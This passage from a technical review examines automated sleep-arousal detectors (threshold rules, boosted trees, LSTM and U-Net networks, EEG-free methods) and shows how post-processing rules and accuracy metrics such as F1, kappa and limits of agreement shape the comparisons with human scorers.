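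### Thresholds, decision trees and memory

Software can also detect arousals without any training. The algorithm in *Validation of an Automatic Arousal Detection Algorithm for Whole-Night Sleep EEG Recordings* measures the power of theta, alpha and fast activity in each second of EEG. The power must be above the sleeper's median for the whole night and more than twice the median of the surrounding seconds. For example, if the median alpha power in the surrounding seconds is 10 units, a second needs more than 20 to pass the second test. The algorithm marks an arousal when three seconds in a row pass both tests, unless they look like a spindle. In REM sleep, muscle activity must also rise.

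Anyone can check such a decision by hand, and it does not depend on the habits of a particular scorer. However, the algorithm can only apply the rules its designers wrote. A scorer judges from the shape of the trace whether the change is abrupt enough, while the algorithm counts any doubling of power that lasts three seconds and passes the other tests. This may be why it marked 1.8 times as many arousals as the scorers in Basel and 2.9 times as many as the scorer in Liège. The 35 sleepers in that test were all healthy. In a patient who has an arousal every half minute, the surrounding seconds contain arousals too, which would raise the threshold and make each arousal harder to detect.

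Kaneda, Ogaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, chose the measurements by hand and trained a program to combine them. The program describes each second with 34 numbers. Of these, 24 come from six EEG channels and the rest from eye movements, chin tone, breathing, oxygen and the sleep stage, which a separate model estimates first. The program adds the same measurements for each of the 30 seconds before and after, for a total of 2,074 numbers, and passes them to a set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether fast EEG activity is above a certain value. The trees are "boosted", meaning that each new one corrects errors left by those before it.

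This design has access to oxygen levels and five more EEG channels than Pitkänen and colleagues' network. However, it reduces each second of signal to a few totals and loses the waveform, so the trees cannot distinguish one large wave from several small ones with the same power. A staging error also carries over into the arousal result, and then into the program's breathing events, because a third model uses the detected arousals as an input.

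Kaneda and colleagues trained their four scorers together before scoring began, and they argue that consistent marks matter more for accuracy than a complicated model. This is plausible, given how much scorers disagree, but they did not test it by training a neural network on the same marks or decision trees on less consistent ones.

A third approach carries information from one second of the recording to the next. *Automatic Detection of Cortical Arousals in Sleep* (Brink-Kjaer, Olesen and colleagues, 2019) describes the Multimodal Arousal Detector, which uses a central EEG channel, both eye channels and the chin EMG. Convolutions first summarise each second separately. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network then processes the summaries in order, calculating at each step which information to keep and which to drop. One LSTM runs forwards and another backwards, so the result for each second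 depends on what happened before and after it. The detector processes five minutes at a time and keeps only the results for the middle half, so each second has at least 75 seconds of context on both sides.

The network's memory suits the arousal rule, which depends on a change from the preceding sleep. The lack of breathing signals is a disadvantage, since scorers also rely on them, but it may also protect against copying a habit of the scorers. If they look harder for arousals around a possible hypopnea, a network with a breathing signal can learn to do the same, which this one can't do directly.

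Brink-Kjaer and colleagues used plain cross-entropy. They compensated for the class imbalance afterwards by counting a second as arousal once its probability reached just 0.225. Pitkänen and colleagues' detector switches to "arousal" at a similar chance, 25%, so the two methods probably lead to similar decisions.

The same study shows that training data can reflect scorers' habits that are unrelated to sleep. In both groups of recordings used for training, scorers had marked more arousals in the middle and late parts of the 30-second epochs than in the early parts. Epoch boundaries should not affect when arousals occur. The researchers attribute the pattern to scoring software that shows 30 seconds at a time.

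General sleep models may eventually make separate arousal detectors unnecessary, but the evidence from *AnySleep* is limited. Its arousal test measured only the share of arousal time that the program labeled as wake. It did not count false alarms, so a program that labeled the whole night as wake would score 100%.

### DeepSleep and the PhysioNet 2018 Challenge

Many published detectors come from a 2018 competition run by PhysioNet, a project that shares medical recordings with researchers. The task was to detect arousals in sleep studies from Massachusetts General Hospital. The organisers gave teams 994 labelled recordings and tested their programs on another 989, whose labels they kept secret. Secret labels are a good safeguard, because a developer who tries many versions on the same test recordings ends up fitting the program to them.

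*DeepSleep convolutional neural network allows accurate and fast detection of sleep arousal* (Li and Guan, 2021) describes the winner, DeepSleep. Like Pitkänen and colleagues' detector, it is a U-Net, but it processes the whole night at once, with 13 signals at 200 values per second. Its encoder shortens more than 8 million time points to 256, each covering almost three minutes. The decoder then produces a probability for every 5 milliseconds. During training, Li and Guan randomly swapped the six EEG channels with one another, and the chest signal with the abdominal one. This stopped the network from relying on one particular electrode and clearly improved its results.

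Li and Guan also tested how much context the network needs by varying the input length from about 20 seconds to about 10 minutes. Longer inputs consistently gave better results. They conclude that arousals depend on patterns that span minutes or even hours, although scorers judge them from less than a minute of signal.

That conclusion depends on which arousals the competition counted, and it did not count those caused by apneas and hypopneas. According to Pitkänen and colleagues, 99.6% of the remaining target arousals were respiratory effort-related arousals (RERAs). Scorers mark these on the breathing signals, so a program could do well by finding stretches of laboured breathing, even if it was poor at recognising a shift in the EEG. The competition hardly tested detection of spontaneous arousals or those linked to leg movements.

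Li and Guan's comparison of signals fits this explanation. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a detector finds arousals without raising false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would have scored 0.072 here. The network scored 0.520 with all 13 signals, 0.476 with only the chin, chest and abdominal signals, and around 0.3 with only the six EEG channels. The low EEG score is surprising because the AASM manual defines arousals by the EEG, but it would be expected if the network were detecting breathing events. Long inputs may help for the same reason, since laboured breathing tends to recur many times in a night.

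DeepSleep's design can also learn from arousal labels other than RERAs. Li and Guan trained it on recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study, which had its own arousal marks, and performance was similar. They trained a new model for each dataset, so the results do not show that the winning program would work on other data. The competition scores are not directly comparable with scores for ordinary arousals.

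### Detectors that work without EEG

Many home sleep tests record breathing, oxygen and pulse but no EEG. Without EEG, scorers can't score arousals in the normal way, so they miss hypopneas that count only because of an arousal. Some developers have tried to solve this by detecting the body's reaction to an arousal instead.

Arousals often cause clear changes in heart activity and breathing. *Coupling analysis of heart rate variability and cortical arousal* cites several studies in which arousals changed heart activity. In *Detecting arousals and sleep from respiratory inductance plethysmography*, Finnsson, Erlingsson and colleagues (2025) describe a brief, gasp-like increase in breathing that follows an arousal even if the airway was open all along. Their detector, Nox BodySleep 2.0, uses only the belts around the chest and abdomen. Most of the researchers work for its manufacturer, Nox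 Medical.

In *Autonomic arousal detection and cardio-respiratory sleep staging* (2023), Ross, Fonseca and colleagues, most of them from Philips, trained a network first to work out heart rate from a finger sensor's pulse signal, then to find arousals from heart rate and airflow together. In *Combining Signals for EEG-Free Arousal Detection during Home Sleep Testing* (2024), Boudabous, Millet and Bacry started with single signals from MESA recordings and added others one at a time to find the best combination.

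| Study | Signals | Test recordings | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnsson and colleagues | Chest and abdominal belts | 1,299 | Technologists at sleep clinics | Arousal-index ICC 0.74; limits of agreement −32 to 24 per hour |
| Ross and colleagues | Pulse and airflow | 245 | Somnolyzer, autoscoring software that uses EEG | Arousal-index ICC 0.73; limits of agreement −24 to 24 per hour |
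| Boudabous and colleagues | Chest belt, heart rate, sleep or wake | 255 | MESA scorers | F1 score 0.607 |

The limits of agreement, the range that should contain the error for about 95% of patients, are very wide. If Ross and colleagues' detector gives an arousal index of 30, the EEG-based index could plausibly be between 6 and 54. They also compared their detector with other software, Somnolyzer, so these limits don't account for any errors Somnolyzer made.

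The ICCs look better than these limits because the patients differed so much from one another. When Finnsson and colleagues split their patients by sleep apnea severity, the ICC was between 0.54 and 0.68 in every group, lower than the 0.74 for all patients together. They compare their 0.74 with the 0.41 from the ten-scorer study and conclude that the detector agrees with scorers about as well as scorers agree with each other. But the participants in the ten-scorer study varied less, so the comparison favors the detector.

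Finnsson and colleagues' results also show how errors can cancel out in a total count. Their detector found 241,817 arousals and the technologists found 241,377, but the detector found an arousal in only 66.1% of the 30-second epochs in which technologists had marked one. It missed about 85,000 of these epochs and falsely detected arousals in about 105,000 others.

Two kinds of error are inherent in this approach. The first is missing arousals with little or no reaction in the body. Boudabous and colleagues compared their detector with DeepCAD, an earlier program that uses the electrocardiogram, on the same recordings. DeepCAD's F1 score was 0.613, almost identical to their detector's. Each program found about 3,300 arousals that the other missed, but 31% of all the arousals that scorers had marked went undetected by both. Some of these marks may have been doubtful. Other arousals probably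 changed the heartbeat and breathing too little for any such program to detect.

The second is a reaction in the body without an arousal in the brain. Ross and colleagues examined three patients for whom their detector reported arousal indexes of 59, 55 and 65, while the EEG-based indexes were 5, 8 and 16. In two patients, the heart and breathing had reacted to breathing events that did not disturb the EEG, and in the third, to periodic leg movements. These reactions may matter for health, but they are not arousals under the AASM rule.

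Heart disease can also make the detector miss real arousals. In one patient with a severe heart rhythm disorder, the EEG-based index was 75 and the detector's was 24. Beta blockers and other drugs that affect heart rate could cause similar problems, but Ross and colleagues did not test this. Finnsson and colleagues chose belts partly to avoid this weakness, but they warn that poor belts or heavily filtered signals could make their detector less accurate.

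How well software detects arousals depends considerably on which body signal it uses. In Boudabous and colleagues' tests of single signals, the chest belt reached an F1 score of 0.563, compared with 0.487 for heart rate and 0.484 for snoring. Adding heart rate and a sleep-wake signal to the chest belt raised the score to 0.607. Human scorers had used the EEG to produce the sleep-wake signal, so a home test would have to estimate it. In simulations, the sleep-wake signal still helped when up to 30% of it was wrong.

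Even an imperfect arousal detector can improve a home sleep apnea test. Ross and colleagues checked how often such a test put patients in the same severity category as a full sleep study. The two agreed for 70.2% of patients when the home test counted breathing events per hour of recording. Estimating sleep time from the pulse and breathing raised agreement to 77.1%, and adding the detected arousals raised it to 80.4%. Adding arousals also reduced underestimates of severity from 32 patients to 18, but increased overestimates from 24 to 30. All these recordings came from sleep laboratories, where staff can fix a loose sensor. Results could be worse at home, where patients put on the sensors themselves.

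## How probabilities become counted arousals and how accuracy is measured

A short piece of code converts a night of arousal probabilities into a count. Studies often describe this code in a few lines, but its settings can double or halve a patient's arousal index. The settings of the accuracy test can also make the same detector appear more or less accurate.

### From probabilities to events

Most detectors go through some version of these steps:

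1. Mark every second whose probability is above a threshold.
2. Join consecutive marked seconds into one event.
3. Drop events shorter than 3 seconds, the minimum in the AASM rule.
4. Deal with events that are too close together, since the rule requires 10 seconds of sleep before an arousal.

Developers disagree most about the last step, which is how to handle events that are close together. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues merge events that are less than 10 seconds apart. Pitkänen and colleagues keep the first event and discard the second. Kaneda and colleagues merge events only if the gap between them is 5 seconds or less.

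Suppose the probability is above the threshold from seconds 100 to 106, 112 to 116 and 123 to 128. The gaps last 6 and 7 seconds.

| Rule | Events that remain | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Merge across gaps under 10 seconds | 100–128 | 1 |
| Discard an event less than 10 seconds after the last counted one | 100–106, 123–128 | 2 |
| Bridge gaps of up to 5 seconds | 100–106, 112–116, 123–128 | 3 |

If this pattern occurred ten times an hour, the same probabilities would give an arousal index of 10, 20 or 30, depending on how events are counted. Under the discarding rule, the third event is counted because it starts 17 seconds after the last counted arousal. A program that measured the gap from the discarded event would discard the third event too. Pitkänen and colleagues' description fits either version. The stricter version is arguably closer to the AASM rule, which requires stable sleep.

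The order of the steps also affects the arousal count. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues merge events before dropping short ones, so two 2-second bursts separated by 2 seconds become one 6-second arousal. Pitkänen and colleagues drop short events first, which removes both bursts.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold decides which kind of error a detector makes more often. Two measures keep the errors apart. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are in the reference score, and recall is the share of the reference arousals that the detector found. With TP for correct marks (true positives), FP for false marks and FN for missed arousals:

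precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The F1 score, their harmonic mean, combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose another stretch of sleep contains nine possible arousals, all far apart. A human scorer marked five of them, and the detector gave those five probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.32. It gave the other four 0.70, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35.

| Threshold | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
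|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Lowering the threshold finds more of the arousals and adds more false ones. F1 is highest at 0.50. The last column, F2, is a variant in which a missed arousal weighs four times as much as a false one:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

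F2 is highest at 0.30, where the detector marks nine arousals and the human marked five.

Published detectors differ in what their developers chose to optimise. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues picked a threshold of 0.225 because it gave the best F1 for events, while Kaneda and colleagues picked 0.3 because it gave the smallest average error in the arousal index. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) used F2, on the grounds that missing arousals is worse in a clinic than marking too many. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2024) also recommend F2 in *ALPEC*, a proposed standard for processing and testing arousal detectors. They assume that a person will review the marks and can delete false ones quickly, whereas finding a missed arousal means searching the whole night's recording. That is a good reason if the review takes place, but without it, a threshold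 chosen this way will tend to inflate the index. Kraft and colleagues' best model had an average precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.81, which implies that it marked roughly a third more arousals than the humans did.

The threshold alone is a poor guide to how strict a detector is. In *Towards a Flexible Deep Learning Method for Automatic Detection*, Olesen, Chambon and colleagues (2019) got their best F1 for arousals at a threshold of 0.8, probably because they trained on batches with equal numbers of events and non-events, which raises the predicted probabilities. Developers have to choose the threshold on recordings outside the test set, or the measured accuracy will be too high.

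### What each measure answers

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Precision | If the software marks an arousal, how likely is it to be in the reference score? |
| Recall | How many of the reference arousals did the software find? |
| F1 score | How good is the balance between the two at the chosen threshold? |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | How well do the probabilities separate arousals from other sleep, whatever the threshold? |
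| Limits of agreement | How far off could one patient's arousal index be? |

Developers draw a precision-recall curve by calculating precision and recall at every threshold from 0 to 1 and plotting one against the other. The area under the curve helps them compare two networks on the same recordings before they choose a threshold. However, a laboratory runs its software at one threshold, and the area does not show how the software performs at that threshold.

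The area also depends on how much of the recording counts as arousal, because random guessing gives an area about equal to that share. In *State-of-the-art sleep arousal detection evaluated on a comprehensive clinical dataset*, Ehrlich, Sehr and colleagues (2024) report an area of up to 0.83 and list it beside DeepSleep's 0.55 from the PhysioNet competition. But they lengthened every human mark by 12 seconds before testing, which turns a 9-second arousal into a 21-second one and more than doubles the score from guessing. The competition also counted different arousals, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.55 does not measure the difference between the two networks.

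### High accuracy with half the marks wrong

Accuracy, the share of all seconds that the detector classified correctly, is missing from the table because it is nearly useless for rare events. Pitkänen and colleagues' test on the 50 recordings from the ten-scorer study shows why. They compared their detector, second by second, with the majority score, which contained 47,012 arousal seconds out of about 1.38 million. The detector marked 73,714, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.79. Rounded to the nearest hundred, those figures work out as follows:

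| | Arousal in the majority score | No arousal in the majority score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector marks arousal | 37,200 | 36,500 | 73,700 |
| Detector marks none | 9,800 | 1,296,500 | 1,306,300 |
| Total | 47,000 | 1,333,000 | 1,380,000 |

The detector correctly marked 37,200 seconds as arousal and correctly left 1,296,500 seconds unmarked, an accuracy of 96.6%, even though half the seconds it marked were not arousal in the majority score. A program that never marked an arousal would be right for 1,333,000 seconds, which is also 96.6%.

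Kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, gives a more sensible result. Two scorings with these totals would agree on 91.6% of seconds by chance, so kappa is (0.966 − 0.916) / (1 − 0.916), or 0.60. Precision, recall and F1 avoid the problem by leaving out the 1.3 million seconds that neither scoring marked. F1 here is 0.62.

The precision of 0.50 was calculated second by second, so it does not mean that half the detected arousals were false. The detector's arousals typically started 1.3 seconds before the matching human marks and ended 0.9 seconds after them, so many of the extra seconds lie at the edges of real arousals. When Pitkänen and colleagues compared whole events, precision rose to 0.69 and F1 to 0.74.

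### When a mark counts as correct

The same detector on the same recordings has an F1 of 0.62 or 0.74, depending on whether it is scored by the second or by the event. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues found a similar gap, with 0.68 by the second and 0.76 by the event. The event score is enough for judging the arousal index, but research on how long arousals last also requires accuracy by the second. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026), which describes a general sleep model, reports an F1 of 0.601 for arousals by the event and 0.462 for breathing events by the second, and warns that the two are not directly comparable.

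A third unit is the 30-second epoch, which Finnsson and colleagues used for their breathing-belt detector. Two arousals in the same epoch count as one, and an epoch counts as correct if both the software and the human found an arousal anywhere in it, even if their marks are 20 seconds apart.

Kraft and colleagues show how misleading epoch scoring can be. They tested the same models on 14 patients under an epoch rule and their own event rule. A dummy program that marked an arousal in every epoch got an F2 of 0.53 under the epoch rule and 0 under the event rule, because the event rule rejects any detection of 60 seconds or more. A U-Net that used no EEG and a simpler program that classified 30-second windows both scored 0.59 under the epoch rule. Under the event rule, the U-Net scored 0.62 and the simpler program 0.30, slightly worse than random guessing.

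Event-level tests need a rule for when a detection matches a human mark. The most common rule accepts any overlap. Kaneda and colleagues require an intersection-over-union of at least 0.3, meaning the time both marks share must be at least 30% of the time they cover together. If a human marks 100 to 106 seconds and the software marks 104 to 112, they share 2 seconds out of 12, or 17%. The detection is correct under the any-overlap rule, but under the 0.3 rule it is a false alarm and the human's arousal also counts as missed.

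Stricter overlap rules work only if the human marks are precise, and they often are not. Much scoring software gives an arousal a default length of 3 seconds when the scorer clicks on its start. A 12-second detection that contains such a mark has an intersection-over-union of only 0.25 and would fail Kaneda and colleagues' test, although it may describe the arousal better than the mark does. Olesen and colleagues suspected this problem in their 2019 study, where F1 was highest with the loosest overlap requirement, 0.1.

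Boudabous and colleagues require a detection to cover a minimum share of the human mark. This avoids the problem with short marks but does not limit how long the detection can be.

Other researchers tolerate errors in timing. Nearly all the arousals in Kraft and colleagues' clinical recordings had the default length, so the researchers used only the start of each one. They put a 10-second interval around it and added a tolerance of 15 seconds on each side, so a detection can match if any part of it falls within 20 seconds of the marked start. This is reasonable when arousals are rare, but with 60 evenly spaced arousals an hour, these windows would cover two thirds of the night and many random marks would count as correct. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories still need to test these settings.

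Ehrlich and colleagues instead extended the human marks by 2 seconds at the start and 10 at the end, to include the body's reaction to the arousal. Suppose a human marks an arousal from 100 to 106 seconds and a detector marks one from 107 to 112. The two do not overlap, so they count as one missed arousal and one false detection. After the extension, the human mark runs from 98 to 116 seconds, and the same detection counts as correct. The effect is harder to isolate in their actual test because they also trained the network on the longer marks and dropped detections shorter than 15 seconds.

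A matching rule also has to handle detections long enough to overlap several arousals. If a human had marked all three arousals in the earlier example, the merged event from 100 to 128 would overlap every one. Counting each overlap as a match would give a recall of 100%, although the software counted one arousal instead of three. Kraft and colleagues let each detection match only one human-marked arousal, so recall would be 33%. Their rule is better for clinical use because the index depends on the count.

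### Why 0.76, 0.77 and 0.81 cannot be ranked

These are the event F1 scores that three of the studies report for arousals, and they look like steady progress. The tests behind them were different:

| | Brink-Kjaer and colleagues | Pitkänen and colleagues | Ehrlich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event F1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Test recordings | 996 from three US studies | 205 from MESA | 616 from MESA |
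| Human marks | Not extended | Not extended | Extended by 2 seconds before and 10 after |
| Detections close together | Merged if less than 10 seconds apart | Later one discarded if less than 10 seconds apart | Merged if up to 3 seconds apart |
| Shortest detection | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |

All three count any overlap as a match. Extending the human marks makes an overlap more likely, as does merging detections, which fills the gaps between them. Pitkänen and colleagues point out both effects and conclude that their 0.77 is not directly comparable with either of the other scores. Ehrlich and colleagues give a similar warning under their results table. The 0.81 detector may be the best of the three, but these scores are not enough to establish that.

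The choice of recordings alone can change a score by more than the three scores differ from each other. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues' F1 of 0.76 combines 0.79 on recordings from older men, 0.75 on a family study and 0.70 on a Wisconsin study that supplied no training data. Scorers had marked only the start of each arousal in the Wisconsin recordings, so the researchers assumed that each arousal lasted 3 seconds.

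Studies also combine results across patients in different ways, which may not be obvious from the reported F1. Ehrlich and colleagues pooled the events from all recordings and calculated one F1, which gives patients with many arousals more influence. In *MSED*, Olesen, Jennum and colleagues (2021) calculated F1 for each recording and averaged the results, which gives every patient equal weight. Suppose one patient has 100 arousals and the detector marks 100 events, 80 of them correctly. Another patient has 10 arousals and the detector marks 10 events, 4 of them correctly. The pooled F1 is 0.76, and the average F1 is 0.60.

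### From events to the arousal index

A good F1 does not guarantee a correct arousal index. Take a patient with 140 arousals in 7 hours of sleep, and three detectors:

| | Marks | Correct | False | Missed | F1 | Arousal index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 140 | – | – | – | – | 20.0 |
| Detector A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 0.75 | 14.3 |
| Detector B | 180 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 25.7 |
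| Detector C | 140 | 105 | 35 | 35 | 0.75 | 20.0 |

All three detectors have the same F1 score, but detector B's arousal index is almost twice detector A's. This difference can be seen by dividing recall by precision, which gives the ratio of detected to human-scored arousals if the two are matched one to one. Detector A, with a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.90, detects 71% as many arousals as the human scorer. Readers can use the same calculation to check any study that reports both measures.

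Detector C has a perfect index even though a quarter of its marks are false and it misses a quarter of the arousals. In practice, false and missed arousals usually cancel only in part. On the MESA test recordings, Pitkänen and colleagues' detector marked 37,224 arousals, and the human scorers marked 32,801. The detector's precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.82 imply roughly 10,400 false arousals and 5,900 missed ones, but its total was only about 4,400 too high.

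Developers therefore need to measure the index error separately, patient by patient. The limits of agreement start from the difference between the software's index and the human's for each patient:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of patients fall between the limits. On recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study, Ehrlich and colleagues report a mean difference of 0.05 arousals per hour and a standard deviation of 3.58, which gives limits of about −7 and 7. Kaneda and colleagues' limits are about −15 and 15.

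These limits do not prove that the first detector is better, because the patients differed too. Index errors tend to grow with the number of arousals, as Ehrlich and colleagues found even among patients with normal findings. Kaneda and colleagues' patients with suspected sleep apnea had an average index of 41, about twice the average in the Sleep Heart Health Study. A single pair of limits for all patients can also be too wide for those with few arousals and too narrow for those with many.

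Other summaries of the index leave out more information. The mean difference can be close to zero if the software counts too many arousals in half the patients and too few in the other half. The mean absolute error avoids this by measuring the size of each error regardless of direction, and it was 5.5 arousals per hour for Pitkänen and colleagues' detector on MESA. Correlation does not measure systematic errors, so a detector that reported exactly half of every patient's true index would have a squared correlation of 1. Olesen and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.73 between MSED's arousal index and the human one.

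### What a study has to disclose

Readers can compare accuracy figures only if the study gives these details:

- the unit of comparison (second, event or epoch), and any parts of the night or types of arousal that did not count. In the PhysioNet competition, for example, Li and Guan could not lose points for false alarms during wakefulness, because the organisers left those periods out of the scoring
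- how many people scored each recording, how the researchers combined their marks, and whether they changed the length of any marks
- the threshold, the measure that the developers optimised to choose it, and the recordings they used
- the rules for short events and for events close together, in the order in which the program applies them
- the overlap or tolerance that a match requires, and whether one detection can match several arousals
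- the numbers of correct, false and missed arousals in each recording, so that others can calculate pooled or averaged scores themselves
- the limits of agreement for the arousal index, with the range of indexes among the patients

Scores from different recordings are not comparable, even with complete disclosure. A fair ranking requires running the detectors on the same recordings, from a source that none of them used for training, and applying the same matching rule to each. Brink-Kjaer et al. and Pitkänen et al. have both published their code, so other researchers could compare at least those two detectors this way.

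## How automated scores compare with human scorers

A fair comparison between software and people likewise needs the same recordings and the same kind of reference score for both. Four studies come close to this. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues (2020) tested the Multimodal Arousal Detector against nine technicians. Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset*, tested CAISR, a program that produces a complete sleep report. The other two studies are by Kaneda and colleagues (2026) and Pitkänen and colleagues (2026).

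| | Recordings | Reference score | Software | Individual scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brink-Kjaer and colleagues | 60 | At least 2 of 4 technicians | F1 0.69 | F1 0.32 to 0.71 |
| Tripathi and colleagues | 57 excerpts | Panel of five experts | Kappa 0.45 | Kappa 0.43 to 0.54 |
| Kaneda and colleagues | 27, all from healthy people | At least 2 of 3 scorers | F1 0.81 | F1 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Pitkänen and colleagues | 50 | At least 5 of 10 scorers | F1 0.74 | F1 0.73 (median) |

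In each study, the software did about as well as a typical human scorer. The results can't be ranked against each other because the studies had different patients and matching rules.

### Nine technicians judged by their colleagues

Brink-Kjaer and colleagues used 30 recordings from a Stanford sleep clinic, mostly of patients with disordered breathing, and 30 from the Wisconsin study. Neither source had supplied training data. Nine technicians each scored 33 or 34 recordings, so that every recording had five scorers.

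The researchers then set aside one technician's marks at a time and built a reference from the other four, keeping every arousal that at least two of them had marked. They compared both the excluded technician's marks and the detector's with this reference, so no technician was compared with their own marks.

| Technician | Technician's F1 | Detector's F1 on the same recordings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
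| A | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.755 |
| E | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.038 |
| F | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.016 |
| G | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| H | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| I | 0.32 | 0.71 | below 0.001 |

Brink-Kjaer and colleagues treat any p-value below 0.05 as a real difference, and by that standard the detector outperformed five technicians and matched four. But running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, and a common correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056. Only the advantage over technician I is clearly significant at that threshold. The four matches are also uncertain, because about 33 recordings are too few to show that two scorers are equally good.

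The average difference is more informative. The detector scored 0.09 higher than the technicians, but only 0.05 higher when technician I is excluded. This was still a notable result in 2020, because most earlier detectors had been tested on only a few dozen recordings with one or two scorers.

### An expert panel and a crowd of thousands

The AASM runs a training program, Inter-Scorer Reliability, that more than 2,300 sleep centres use to check their technicians. Participants score sets of 200 selected epochs and compare their answers with those of an expert panel. Tripathi and colleagues obtained the sets from 57 recordings, 11,400 epochs in all. Each epoch came with the answer of five experts, some of whom had helped write the AASM manual, and with the most common answer among an average of 6,818 participants, whom the researchers call the crowd. CAISR and three experienced technicians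 from a university sleep laboratory also scored the same epochs.

The test asked only whether an epoch contained an arousal. The panel had found one in 952 epochs, or 8%. From that total and the published agreement figures, it is possible to work out roughly how many epochs everyone else marked:

| | Agreement with the panel | Kappa | Epochs marked (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 97.5% | 0.83 | 8% |
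| Technician 1 | 90.1% | 0.54 | 16% |
| Technician 2 | 92.2% | 0.50 | 9% |
| CAISR | 87.8% | 0.45 | 17% |
| Technician 3 | 90.1% | 0.43 | 11% |

CAISR's kappa falls within the technicians' range, so Tripathi and colleagues conclude that it is as reliable as an experienced technician. But it reached that kappa by marking about twice as many epochs as the panel. The same arithmetic suggests that it found about three quarters of the panel's arousal epochs, and that the panel agreed with only about four in ten of the epochs it marked. Technician 1 also marked about twice as many as the panel, which probably explains why CAISR agreed best with this technician (kappa 0.61). Its kappa with technician 2, who marked about half as many epochs, was only 0.37.

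The crowd did far better than any single technician or CAISR. When thousands of people vote, overmarking and undermarking largely cancel out. Participants also see the panel's answers after each set, and they have good reason to learn its criteria because centres use the program to meet accreditation requirements. This may have improved the crowd's result. Tripathi and colleagues had no access to individual answers, so the 0.83 does not measure how well a typical participant scores.

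CAISR's developers ran this test themselves, though on recordings not used in training. They note that the program's excerpts have unusually clean signals. A clinic's recordings contain artefacts from loose sensors and movement, and the comparison does not show whether CAISR or a technician scores these recordings more accurately.

### Scorers who trained together

In contrast to the ten-scorer study, Kaneda and colleagues had their four scorers, from four institutions, train by scoring the same practice recordings and reviewing the main differences with a lead scorer.

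The main test included 412 healthy people and 178 with suspected sleep apnea. Against one scorer per recording, the program reached an F1 of 0.733, and the limits of agreement for the arousal index were about 15 per hour in either direction. The researchers do not report these limits for pairs of human scorers, so it is unclear whether a second human would have agreed more closely with the first.

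The study compared the program with human scorers only on F1, in 27 recordings that all four had scored. The scorers' F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, and the program's was 0.81. These values are high, especially under a matching rule that requires more than a brief overlap. They suggest that training scorers together helps, but the participants were also healthy sleepers, with an average arousal index of 13. The program's human-level result therefore doesn't extend to patients with apnea, who have many more arousals.

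The researchers judged each scorer against the other three, but judged the program against the three most accurate scorers, which gave the program a slightly more reliable reference. The scorers had a different advantage: they had already practiced on 25 of the 27 recordings and discussed some of the difficult passages. Kaneda and colleagues think this affected only a small part of each recording.

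The program's bigger advantage was that it had been trained on scoring by these same four people. The researchers, most of whom work for the Tokyo company ACCELStars, warn that it may agree less well with scorers elsewhere, even those who are consistent among themselves. Despite its training, the program's F1 for breathing events was 0.77, well below the human scorers' 0.84 to 0.89.

### Ten scorers who did not

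Pitkänen and colleagues trained their detector on US recordings, each marked by one of three scorers, and tested it against ten other scorers' marks on 50 recordings from Iceland. This is the hardest of the four tests and shows most clearly how much the results depend on the choice of scorer.

| | Detector and one scorer (median) | Two scorers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for events | 0.61 | 0.57 |
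| Kappa, second by second | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| ICC for the arousal index | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The median ICC between pairs of scorers is 0.59, higher than the overall ICC of 0.41 in the original ten-scorer study. A median is less sensitive to a few pairs with very poor agreement, and this time the researchers counted only the hours that all ten had scored.

The detector's ICC with individual scorers ranged from 0.07 to 0.87, and its F1 from 0.33 to 0.73. In the original study, the ICC between two human scorers varied about as widely, from 0.04 to 0.88. Two laboratories testing the same software on the same patients could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the accuracy of its arousal index, depending on whose scoring they compared it with.

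The detector's F1 against the majority score was 0.74, practically the same as the scorers' median of 0.73. The comparison somewhat favored the scorers, because each scorer's own marks had helped to form the majority score and the detector's had not. Still, the differences are small, and Pitkänen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them, so it is safest to conclude only that the detector performs about as well as the ten scorers.

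### The detector's errors

The detector marked 5,941 arousals, 16% more than the 5,111 in the majority score. Most of the ten scorers also marked more arousals than the majority score contains, so the detector's count is not unusually high. Both the detector and the human scorers got their best F1 when the researchers lowered the number of votes required for a reference arousal from five to four, which brought the number of reference arousals closest to the detector's total.

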